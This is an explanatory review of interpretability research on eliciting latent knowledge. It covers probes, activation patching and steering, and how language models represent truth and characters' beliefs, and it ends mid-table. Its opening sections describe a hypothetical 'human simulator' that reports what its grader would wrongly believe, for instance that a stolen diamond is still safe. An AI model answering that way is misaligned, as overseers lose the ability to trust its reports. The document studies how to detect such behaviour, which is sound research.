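# How language models represent their own judgments and the beliefs of those who evaluate them

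## Human simulators, truthful reporters and how internal states are read

A language model trained on human judgments can learn to report either what is true or what the people judging it would believe. The two reports differ only where those people are mistaken. AI alignment researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true in such cases "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, and usually explain it using the example of a diamond in a vault.

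An AI system runs the defences of a vault that holds a diamond, and it predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond on its pedestal, then takes the diamond. The system correctly predicts this picture, which it could hardly do without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. The grader, the person whose judgments supply the system's training signal, sees only the picture and believes that the diamond is safe. If someone asks the system whether the diamond is there, it could answer no, based on what it represents as true, or yes, based on what the grader would say.

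The case comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The imagined system has two parts. A predictor takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A reporter, which shares the predictor's computation, answers questions in ordinary language. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. For instance, the predictor might store only what lies at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator would find the diamond among those points and say which place it is in. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

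| What happens | What the camera shows | What the grader believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | Diamond | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

Training adjusts a reporter to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its answers depart from the grader's labels. If the developers train only on cases that the grader can judge with confidence, like those in the top two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly and reach the same loss, so the loss does not favour the translator. If the training data also includes a case from the bottom row, the grader labels it wrongly, and the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator by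 copying the mistake. The forum post *ELK Proposal* explains that the simulator does this because it reproduces the process that made the labels.

Better labels rule out some human simulators but not all. Suppose the person who tampered with the camera writes the label, and so knows the truth. A reporter that imitates a naive observer now does badly, but one that imitates a very thorough observer, who checks every trick a person could think of, still does well. It will fail later, when the tampering relies on physics that no human understands. Developers also can't assume that the translator is simpler and that training will therefore favor it. Simulating a person takes a fixed amount of computation, whereas the computation needed for translation can grow with the size and strangeness of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues offer these as worst-case arguments, not as predictions that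 a given model will become a simulator, and they say it is not obvious which reporter training would find.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a later forum post by a reader of the ARC report, argues that a "human simulator" need not be trying to please anyone, although the name suggests it. In the post's account, the simulator works out an answer from the footage much as a person would, instead of looking it up in the predictor. Since it learned this reasoning from questions people can answer, it can't answer harder ones. The post grants that labels full of human errors would push a model towards predicting what people think. But a simulator that only reasons like a person might have no representation of what the grader believes as distinct from what is true, so a search of its internal states might not find one.

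A language model uses one network both to acquire knowledge and to report it. Predicting text gives it the knowledge, and later training on graded answers shapes how it replies. When the grader cannot check a reply, the reply alone does not show whether the model has become a truthful reporter or a human simulator, so researchers look for two quantities in its internal states. The model's truth judgment is its own internal assessment of whether a statement is true, as far as it can be measured. An attributed belief is what the model represents another agent, such as a character, a user or the grader, as believing.

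ARC has no formal definition of what it means for a model to "know" something, but its report offers informal criteria. One is that some feature of the computation should track the fact in question, and the model should do better at its task because of that tracking. Checking for the feature and checking that the model relies on it require different tools.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token in each layer. Researchers often take the activations at the last token of a sentence, where the model can draw on everything that came before.

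A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from activations while the model itself stays as it was. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a clean example. They took 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, recorded the model's activations on each, fitted a probe on 1,116 of them and tested it on the other 478. Their probe is linear and uses the logistic formula:

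p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w · (h − μ)

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average list over the training statements, and w holds one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers. The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A large positive z gives a probability near 1 and a large negative z a probability near 0. Fitting the probe means choosing w so that true statements get high values and false ones low values. Geometrically, w is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies. (Some probes do without truth labels and use contrast pairs, two copies of a question that differ only in whether the answer given is yes or no.)

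The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A score near 0 is as informative as a score near 1, because the ranking is almost exactly backwards. Poulis and colleagues found that their probe was nearly perfect on plain statements about cities from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 it scored close to 0 on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In those layers it had evidently picked up a property that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. A high AUROC on one set of sentences therefore doesn't show which property the probe is detecting.

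### Information that is present and information that is used

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many properties that can be read from activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length. They add that researchers must still be careful about what they infer from the presence of information in a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that a probe can decode and information that later computation uses. It cites 2021 experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and a probe's accuracy did not track how much a property mattered to behaviour.

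Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing its activations during a run and checking whether the output changes. In a typical experiment, the model reads "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and must continue with TRUE or FALSE. The experimenters first run the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and save the activations. Then they rerun the Chicago prompt, swapping in the saved activations at one token and one layer at a time. If a swap makes TRUE more likely, the activations at that token and layer carry something the answer depends on.

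In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a truth probe relies on also affect a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 components, called features. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only about 12% of the features near the top of one ranking were also near the top of the other. Removing these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped about 1%. When they ranked features on half of the statements and removed them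 on the other half, shared features flipped 12% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%, so it is better established that the shared features have a larger effect than how much larger it is. Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False", whichever was correct, so removing the features changed the model's answers without making it honest.

A model can also use information that probes barely detect, so a probe's failure to find information doesn't show that it is missing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but swapping those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there.

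*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Marks and Tegmark, is the best-known use of these tools on truth and also contains the Chicago experiment. Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction, a single line in activation space along which true statements separate from false ones whatever the subject. Their simplest method subtracts the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark then added the direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels a false statement TRUE as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse.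 With a direction learned from city statements and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones. A logistic probe trained on the same data classified the Spanish statements about as well, but its direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

One of their comparisons calls for some caution, because a direction learned from text that was merely probable or improbable, with no truth labels, still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in that model. This may be because the true Spanish statements were also the probable ones. It is also doubtful that there is a single truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that general directions coexist with narrow ones that work for only one kind of truth, and that the narrow ones steer a model more effectively.

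Marks and Tegmark acknowledge the limitation that matters most for the vault. All their curated statements are simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". A grader would get nearly every one right, so a direction that tracked the grader's belief would pass the same tests as one that tracked the truth. Distinguishing the two directions requires a disagreement set, made up of questions on which the grader's belief differs from the truth.

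### What the inside of a human simulator could look like

Suppose a model has become a human simulator and says the diamond is safe whenever the grader would think so. Its activations could be arranged in at least three ways.

A model may represent the truth and the grader's belief separately, and base its answer on the grader's belief. A truth probe would then show that the diamond is gone while the model says it is there. Changing the activations that represent the grader's belief would change the answer, but changing those that represent the model's own judgment would not. The vault story assumes something close to this, since the predictor has to represent the theft in order to predict the footage. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of 197 proposed solutions, points out that the simulator needs the predicted footage, while the translator needs the intermediate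 results from which the predictor derived it. If two worlds produced the same footage but only one had a theft, a simulator would give the same answer for both and a translator would give different answers. Of the three arrangements, this one makes a simulator easiest to catch, because the truth can be read from the model's activations.

The model may instead represent only the grader's belief. One would expect this if the account in *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* applied to a whole network, so that the model reasoned as a person would, reached the same conclusions and computed nothing else. The grader is wrong on every question in a disagreement set of yes-or-no questions, so a truth probe that actually detected the grader's belief would score near 0, and one that detected nothing relevant would score about 0.5. Neither score would prove that the model doesn't represent the truth,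 for the reason the counting models illustrate. If the model doesn't represent it, no probe can recover it. The model would then be mistaken rather than evasive, and ARC would not count its answer as a failure to report what it knows.

Or the model may store both in a shared form, with one internal format for "this counts as true" that it fills in according to whose view it is voicing, and a further signal that selects the view. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found roughly this behaviour in Gemma 3, a model from Google. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers, and included examples from conversations in which a user had told the model to answer everything in reverse, so that the probe would not just follow what the model was about to say. They then gave the model a scripted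 argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious. The probe's readings on questions about consciousness swung back and forth as the model took one side and then the other. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to role-play and doubt that the model's knowledge changed. In two other role-play conversations, readings on general science questions stayed roughly the same, so the switching seems to affect only topics on which the role has a view.

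If a model represented its own judgments and its grader's beliefs in the same form, it would be easy to conclude, wrongly, that the model didn't represent the truth at all. Whether the truth was missing or represented in this shared form, a truth probe would read "the diamond is there" while the model answered as its grader. The two cases would look different only if something in the prompt made the model answer from another point of view, and the same probe, on the same question, then read "gone".

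## Probes that read a story character's belief and the facts of the story

Stories are an easy source of disagreement sets because the writer decides both what happens and what each character finds out. Psychologists use such stories to test whether children can attribute beliefs to other people, an ability they call theory of mind. In the classic test, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who expects Sally to look in the basket is distinguishing Sally's belief from the toy's real location.

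In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for the same separation in a language model's activations. Their stories come from BigToM, a test that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. Every story follows a template in which a character wants something, acts and forms a belief. An event then changes the situation, and the character either notices or doesn't. GPT-4 filled in 200 templates, from which Gandhi and colleagues composed 5,000 test items. Two of them checked half of the templates and judged that 92% and 96% kept to the intended structure.

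In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, then a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a statement about the pitcher and gave the statement two labels, one for whether Noor would accept it and one for whether an omniscient reader would.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Noor's label | Omniscient reader's label |
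|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | True |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | False |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | False | True |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | True | False |

The labels agree when Noor sees the swap and disagree when she misses it. A probe that detected only the facts of the story would therefore always get the reader's label right, but would get Noor's label right only half the time.

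Noor's label is also harder to compute because it depends on both whether the statement is true in the story and whether she saw the swap. No weighted sum of those two facts gives the right label in all four rows, so a linear probe given only those facts could get at most three rows right, or 75%. If a linear probe does better, the model has probably already combined the two facts.

### Probing each attention head

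Zhu and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. It has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers gave the model a story and a statement, but no question, and recorded every head's activations at the last token. They then fitted two logistic probes per head, one for each label.

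Many heads beyond the first few layers encoded the facts of the story. The best predicted the reader's label with 97.8% accuracy, averaged over 100 random splits. On Noor's label, most heads did no better than guessing, but a small group in the middle layers scored above 80% on a single split. Picking the best of a thousand heads on one split tends to overstate their accuracy. Over 100 splits, the best head averaged 78.3%.

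This is only slightly above the 75% that a probe could reach without the model combining anything. However, a probe that got three rows right would be perfect on one version of the story and at chance on the other. The best head scored 80.7% when the character's belief was true and 76.2% when it was false, so the evidence that the model really represents the character's belief is stronger than the narrow margin suggests.

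Zhu and colleagues also trained a joint probe to say which of the four rows a story and statement belong to. It computes one score per row and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(row k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3) + e^(z_4)), where z_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here h is the head's list of activations, and w_k and b_k are the weights and the constant for row k. Guessing gives 25% accuracy. A head that carried only the facts could narrow the choice to two rows and so reach 50%. The best head averaged 79.0%, so a single head can carry both the character's belief and the facts.

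Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units, which are not limited to weighted sums, scored higher overall, but they are weaker evidence because such a probe could combine the information itself. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about nonlinear probes that recovered the board state from a model trained on Othello games.

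### Steering the model's answers

Without intervention, Mistral mostly answered questions about a character's belief with the facts of the story. It was right in 95% of true-belief stories and 33% of false-belief ones. For example, it would usually answer that Noor believes the pitcher contains almond milk, even though she never saw the swap and some of Mistral's attention heads represented her actual belief. By contrast, a human simulator in the vault would represent the facts but answer with the mistaken belief.

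To see whether these representations affect the answers, Zhu and colleagues changed the activations of the most accurate heads while the model wrote:

new activation = old activation + α · σ · θ

The direction θ comes from a probe, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. They chose α and the number of heads by trying combinations, and settled on 16 heads for Mistral. They compared four directions: a random one, one towards "the character accepts this", one away from "this is true in the story", and the joint probe's direction for "the character accepts this, and it is false". They repeated the test on DeepSeek-7B, another open model. In the table, "Both" is the share of stories for which a model answered both versions correctly.

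| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Towards the character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Away from the facts | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Joint | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

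In Mistral, the joint direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs but lowered it by ten points on true ones. Random directions had almost no effect, so the change isn't just a result of disturbing the model. The direction that reads only the character's belief had no effect either, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's strong representation of the facts overpowers it. Part of the joint direction's effect must come from weakening that representation, since pushing the model away from the facts alone brought false-belief accuracy to 49%.

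The two versions of a story have opposite right answers, so a model that gets exactly one right has given the same answer whether or not the character saw the event (setting aside a few answers in the wrong format). Under the joint direction, the share of stories where this happened fell from 66% to 35% in Mistral but rose from 46% to 61% in DeepSeek. Mistral's answers came to depend more on what the character had seen. DeepSeek mostly switched from favouring the facts to favouring the outdated belief, so its false-belief score jumped while its score for getting both versions right barely changed.

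Even Mistral's gain somewhat overstates how much steering changed the beliefs the model attributes to characters. Steering corrected 33 of 100 false-belief answers, but in at least three of those 33, the unsteered model had already written the right belief next to the wrong answer letter. In one, it picked the option in which Juan, a chef, believes his tomatoes are crushed, then wrote that Juan believes they are ripe.

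BigToM has two further tasks: predicting what a character will do next, and inferring what the character believes from what they did. Zhu and colleagues applied the joint directions from the original task to both new tasks. Mistral's rate of answering both versions of a story correctly rose from 26% to 33% on predicting actions and from 16% to 22% on inferring beliefs, but its true-belief accuracy on inferring beliefs fell from 91% to 73%. DeepSeek's rate rose from 31% to 37% on predicting actions and stayed level on inferring beliefs.

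The directions also worked on ToMi, an older set of stories in which people move objects between containers. They raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, while with random directions it was 63.3%. Heads that predicted beliefs well in BigToM tended to do so in ToMi too, with a correlation of 0.86. A pattern specific to BigToM's wording would be unlikely to transfer this well, but both sets rely on the same kind of event, a change that a character misses.

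### Other models, other prompts and video

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) extended the probing to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models, again with BigToM. They probed the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, instead of single heads. The facts of the story were easy to read everywhere, with probes reaching 95% accuracy even on the smallest Pythia, which has 70 million parameters. The character's belief could be read only from the middle layers, and accuracy depended heavily on the model. It reached about 80% on Llama-2-13B and about 60% on Pythia-12B, which was trained on roughly a seventh as much text.

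Fine-tuning helped smaller models most. At the best layer, the chat versions of Llama-2 beat the base versions by 20 points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion. The improvement doesn't require human feedback. The Llama-2 chat models had trained on it, and learning to please graders might teach a model to represent other people's beliefs, but a Pythia model fine-tuned only on example instructions and answers also gained up to 26 points.

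Bortoletto and colleagues tested whether the probes were memorising their training data. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, and probes restricted to a few of the activations' main components kept most of their accuracy. These results make memorisation unlikely, but the probes could still be detecting some other property that correlates with the label, as happened with the truth probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted to statements about cities.

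They also found that Zhu and colleagues' code raises every below-chance score to 50%. Overfitting probably caused those low scores, since the probes for one Llama-2 model scored at chance when Bortoletto and colleagues trained them for fewer than ten steps.

The probes' accuracy in reading the character's belief depended on wording. It generally dropped when the experimenters put ten random tokens before the statement or added an irrelevant statement from another story. It dropped even when they added "in the end" to make clear which moment the statement referred to. Stating the character's initial belief outright raised it. Accuracy on the facts of the story hardly fell, and was still around 95% with an irrelevant statement added. Models' answers can be fragile too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that models are somewhat sensitive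 to characters' beliefs, though less than people are, and that this sensitivity breaks down under minor changes to the stories. According to van Duijn and colleagues, frontier models now match people on many theory-of-mind tests but still make mistakes when the format is changed in simple ways.

Steering gave mixed support to the original result. Zhu and colleagues' method brought only modest gains on the Llama-2 models. A newer, simpler method, which adds the average difference between activations on right and wrong answers while the model writes, worked much better. Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right for 47% of stories without steering, 59% with the older method and 91% with the newer one.

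Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the added vector as a direction for taking another agent's perspective. But adding it also raised accuracy on true beliefs, from 84% to 97%, so it may instead push models towards correct answers in general. They report that accuracy also rose on a control test in which the event changes nothing. However, the control scores are identical to the true-belief scores for all 12 models, so they are probably not a separate measurement.

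Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, extended the experiment to models that take in video as well as text. In their 1,296 short scenes, a yellow figure watches a white one enter a red room, then enters a green room and either shuts the door or leaves it open. The white figure then moves to a purple room. If the door is shut, the yellow figure should still believe the white one is in the red room. In two models of about seven billion parameters, probes on many attention heads from the middle layers onwards separated what Li and colleagues labelled true from what they labelled false.

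Those labels differ from the ones in the barista story. For false-belief scenes, the "true" examples showed the model the yellow figure's limited view, and the "false" examples showed it the complete view. A probe could succeed by detecting which video the model had received, even if the model did not represent any belief.

The steering results are also hard to interpret. With steering, LLaVA-Next-Video answered both versions correctly in 22.0% of scenes, up from 0.8%, but random guessing would give 25%. For the other model, Qwen2-VL, Li and colleagues report 60.4% accuracy on true beliefs, 97.4% on false beliefs and 31.2% on both. If the first two figures are correct, the third must be at least 57.8%. The study shows that researchers can apply the method to video, but it adds little evidence that models distinguish beliefs from facts.

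### The facts of a story and the model's own judgment

A probe for the omniscient reader's label measures whether the model has followed the story. Whether Noor's pitcher contains almond milk depends only on the text, and the model has no other information about that pitcher. The result from the smallest Pythia also suggests this, because a model that small has learned little about the world and still represented the facts of the stories almost perfectly. Zhu and colleagues instead treat the label as the model's own belief, which is why their title refers to the "self". Van Duijn and colleagues interpret the result similarly, treating the model as a reader whose belief differs from the character's.

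The kind of truth judgment that matters for the vault would draw on what the model has learned about the world. Suppose that in a story Paris had become the capital of Italy and one character hadn't heard. The character's belief, the facts of the story and the model's knowledge would then be three separate things, and a probe for the reader's label might follow either the story or the model's knowledge. BigToM doesn't test such cases systematically. Zhu and colleagues therefore showed that a model can represent a character's belief separately from the facts of a story, but not whether it keeps that belief separate from its own judgment of what is true.

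A model also learns about a story character differently from how it would learn about a grader. In BigToM, one sentence states whether the character saw the event ("Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk"). Without that sentence, the label for Noor's belief would be undefined. A grader usually doesn't appear in the prompt, so to simulate one, a model would have to learn from past labels what graders tend to miss. Graders' mistakes may come from misconceptions or faulty reasoning as well as from unseen events.

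Explicit wording may also let a model rely on verbal cues instead of tracking beliefs. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested Olmo2 13B, an open model, on stories in which one character moves an object, sometimes without another's knowledge. The character who moved the object knows where it is, but when the question contained a phrase such as "Marta thinks", with Marta as the mover, the model favoured the old location. The word "thinks" seems to have prompted a false-belief answer regardless of what Marta knew. Probing alone can't distinguish such a shortcut from tracking who saw what, because it locates a result without showing how the model reached it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) and *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) investigate the mechanism.

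## Where a model keeps a character's belief apart from reality

Two research groups have traced how a model gets from a story to an answer about a character's belief. They copied activations from a run on one text, the donor, into a run on another, the recipient, much as Marks and Tegmark did with Toronto and Chicago. The newer experiments test a guess about what the copied activations do by predicting how the model will answer if the guess is right. In the most informative cases, the model would not give the predicted answer to either text on its own.

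### Looking back by order of mention

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues wrote very simple stories for *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque and, unless the story says otherwise, neither character sees what the other does. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character has no belief about it. When asked about Carla's beliefs, the model should answer "coffee" for the cup and "unknown" for the bottle.

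The researchers needed new stories because it is hard to change one detail at a time in BigToM's. If an open gate releases a flood, for example, the rest of the story no longer makes sense with the gate closed. Most of the models they tried were unreliable even on the new stories, which were simple. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 72% of the time, but only 31% when the stories included sentences about who could see whom. The researchers therefore studied three models that scored above 80% with and without such sentences: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model answered correctly.

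On this account, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second. These marks, called ordering IDs, take up a small part of the activations and are the same whatever the name or drink. At the word "coffee", the model also stores the marks of the character and container that go with it.

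Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model marks "Carla" in the question as the second character and "cup" as the second container, and copies both marks to the last token of the prompt. In the binding lookback, attention at the last token matches these marks against those stored with each drink. They match at "coffee", so attention retrieves the mark stored there, "second drink". The last token still doesn't hold the word itself, so in the answer lookback, attention uses this mark to find the drink and retrieve "coffee".

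Both lookbacks work rather like a cloakroom, where one copy of a number stays with the coat and the owner carries the other. The copy stored with the information is the address, the copy at the later token is the pointer, and the information is the payload. An attention head compares the two copies with a dot product:

weight on earlier token s ∝ e^(q · k_s / √d)

Here q is a list of d numbers that the head computes from the activations at the last token, and k_s is a similar list computed at token s. If the pointer matches the address at s, the dot product of q and k_s is large and the head copies mostly from token s.

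If this account is right and the last token holds only a mark such as "second drink" for several layers, copying its activations from those layers into another story should transfer the mark but not the drink. Prakash and colleagues tested this with a donor story in which Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. Asked about Carla's cup, the model should answer "coffee" for the recipient story and "tea" for the donor. When they copied the last token's activations beyond layer 56 of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea", so the activations held the drink itself by then. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the recipient. The copied activations had evidently carried the mark "first drink".

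Another experiment changed the marks stored with the drinks. The donor was the same as the recipient except that its two sentences were swapped, so beer came second. The researchers replaced the recipient's activations at "beer" with the donor's activations at "beer", and did the same for "coffee". The drinks stayed the same, but beer now had the marks that belonged to Carla and her cup. Between layers 33 and 38, this switched the model's answer from "coffee" to "beer".

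They also swapped the marks at the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34. This switched the answer only if they held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the change reached both the address and the pointer, which still matched, so the answer stayed the same. This result would be hard to explain if the model simply associated Carla's name with coffee.

### When one character can see the other

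If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer about Bob and the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues attribute the model's handling of this change to a third step, the visibility lookback. The model gives the sentence about who sees whom its own marker, keeping one copy there and sending another to the question. When the copies match, the model retrieves information about the observed character and adds it to what the observer knows.

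To test this, they took activations from a story in which the character could see and copied them into a story in which the character couldn't. Copying at the visibility sentence alone changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10 to 23. Copying at the question and answer tokens alone worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither worked alone, but copying at both places did. This fits a lookback in those layers, since changing only one place would leave the pointer and address mismatched.

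It is less clear what information the model brings forward. The researchers blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier parts of the story and concluded that this information, the payload, is probably the ordering ID of the observed character, but they call this speculation. Stories with only two characters offer few ways to tell the possibilities apart. All the models they tested could handle three-character stories when no character could see another, and Qwen2.5-14B used the same two lookbacks. None could reliably handle three-character stories with visibility statements.

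Nobody in these stories has a false belief. Carla either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, whereas a misled grader holds a definite but false belief. For false beliefs, Prakash and colleagues have only what they call preliminary evidence, from BigToM stories like Noor's. Llama-3-70B again seemed to hold a pointer at the last token from about layer 33 to layer 51, and the answer after layer 59. Copying the sentence about what the character saw from a true-belief story into a false-belief one, or the reverse, switched the answer to the other state. However, the information was in substantially different subspaces than in the restaurant stories. The model may follow the same procedure in both, but a subspace found with one set of stories won't necessarily locate the same information in the other.

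Order alone also doesn't explain how models retrieve answers from longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", and asked who loved what. Near the beginning and end of a list, models retrieved the answer by its position. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma-2-2B, the model they examined most closely, and models relied more on the word in the question or on a pointer directly to the answer word. A formula combining all three methods predicted Gemma's choices with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming that every answer was equally likely.

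In the restaurant stories, nothing changes after the characters fill their containers, but most false beliefs come from a change that someone misses. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied descriptions of objects being put into and taken out of boxes. At the end of the text, probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object was in the box the question was about with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model apparently doesn't track the contents of all the boxes as it reads, and instead gathers the relevant information once it reaches the question.

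Tang and colleagues also found that models handle an object's removal crudely, with a tag that suppresses its name throughout. They didn't test beliefs, but such a tag could cause errors in a story where one character sees the removal and another doesn't.

### Finding the subspace that holds the colour

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han put a false belief and the fact that contradicts it into the same prompt, in either order: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then has to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is", where the right answer is blue, or "In fact the cup is", where the right answer is red. If the prompt ends with just "The cup is", models usually give the real colour.

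The main experiments used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. These models tended to repeat the last colour they had read, so each prompt began with a few worked examples. The examples were worded differently from the test to stop the model from learning which sentence to copy.

Prakash and colleagues mostly copied all the activations at a token, then checked that a smaller part was enough. Steele and colleagues searched for the smaller part directly, with a method called distributed alignment search. It replaces the activations along a few directions and leaves the rest alone:

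new activations = h + P(d − h)

Here h is the recipient's list of activations at a token and d is the donor's. P keeps only the part of their difference that lies in a chosen subspace, typically made up of eight directions out of several thousand. The search tries a subspace, checks how likely the model becomes to give the desired answer, and adjusts the directions, but not the model, to make that answer more likely. Steele and colleagues then tested the subspace on new items and compared it with random subspaces of the same size.

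They first looked for the subspace that holds the colour. Suppose the donor says that Anna believes the cup is green. If swapping the subspace at the believed colour makes the model say that Anna thinks the cup is green, the subspace controls the answer to the belief question. Steele and colleagues then used the same directions on the question about reality, and measured how much of the effect carried over:

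transfer = (effect on the other question − random effect) / (effect on its own question − random effect)

A transfer score of 0 means the subspace did no better than random directions on the other question, and a score of 1 means it worked equally well on both. The scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 in the three main models. The result held at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B, and transfer was 0.94 in Qwen2.5-14B when the items described materials instead of colours. The models seem to store a believed colour and a real colour in the same format. Steele and colleagues call this format the value slot, although it can hold "blue" at one word and "red" at another.

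The slot also holds beliefs the model has to work out. In another set of items, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. The model should infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. In base models, a subspace trained on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, with transfer between 0.74 and 0.97. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases. Adding a sentence about what the character saw hardly ever changed a stated belief. Steele and colleagues suggest that the visibility lookback fills the slot when the prompt doesn't state the belief, but they haven't traced that step inside the model.

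### The router

Since the slot treats both colours alike, something else must determine which one the model outputs. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last token of the question. They took a donor sentence about a different object in a different colour, such as a belief that a bowl is green, and copied a small subspace from it into the prompt about Anna's red cup, which ends with "The cup is". Without this change, the model would output "red". If the subspace carried a colour, the model should output "green". If it carried an instruction to report a belief, the model should output "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup is.

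The model always gave the believed colour rather than the donor's. A subspace from a statement about reality did the reverse, always switching an answer about belief to the real colour. Steele and colleagues call these subspaces routers. The belief router and the reality router point in nearly unrelated directions, and neither has much effect when substituted for the other. The last column of the table gives the larger effect of the two substitutions, on the same scale as transfer.

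| Model | Correct before any change: belief, reality | Transfer of the colour subspace | Answers switched by the right router | Effect of the wrong router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98%, 100% | 0.95 | 100% | 0.16 |
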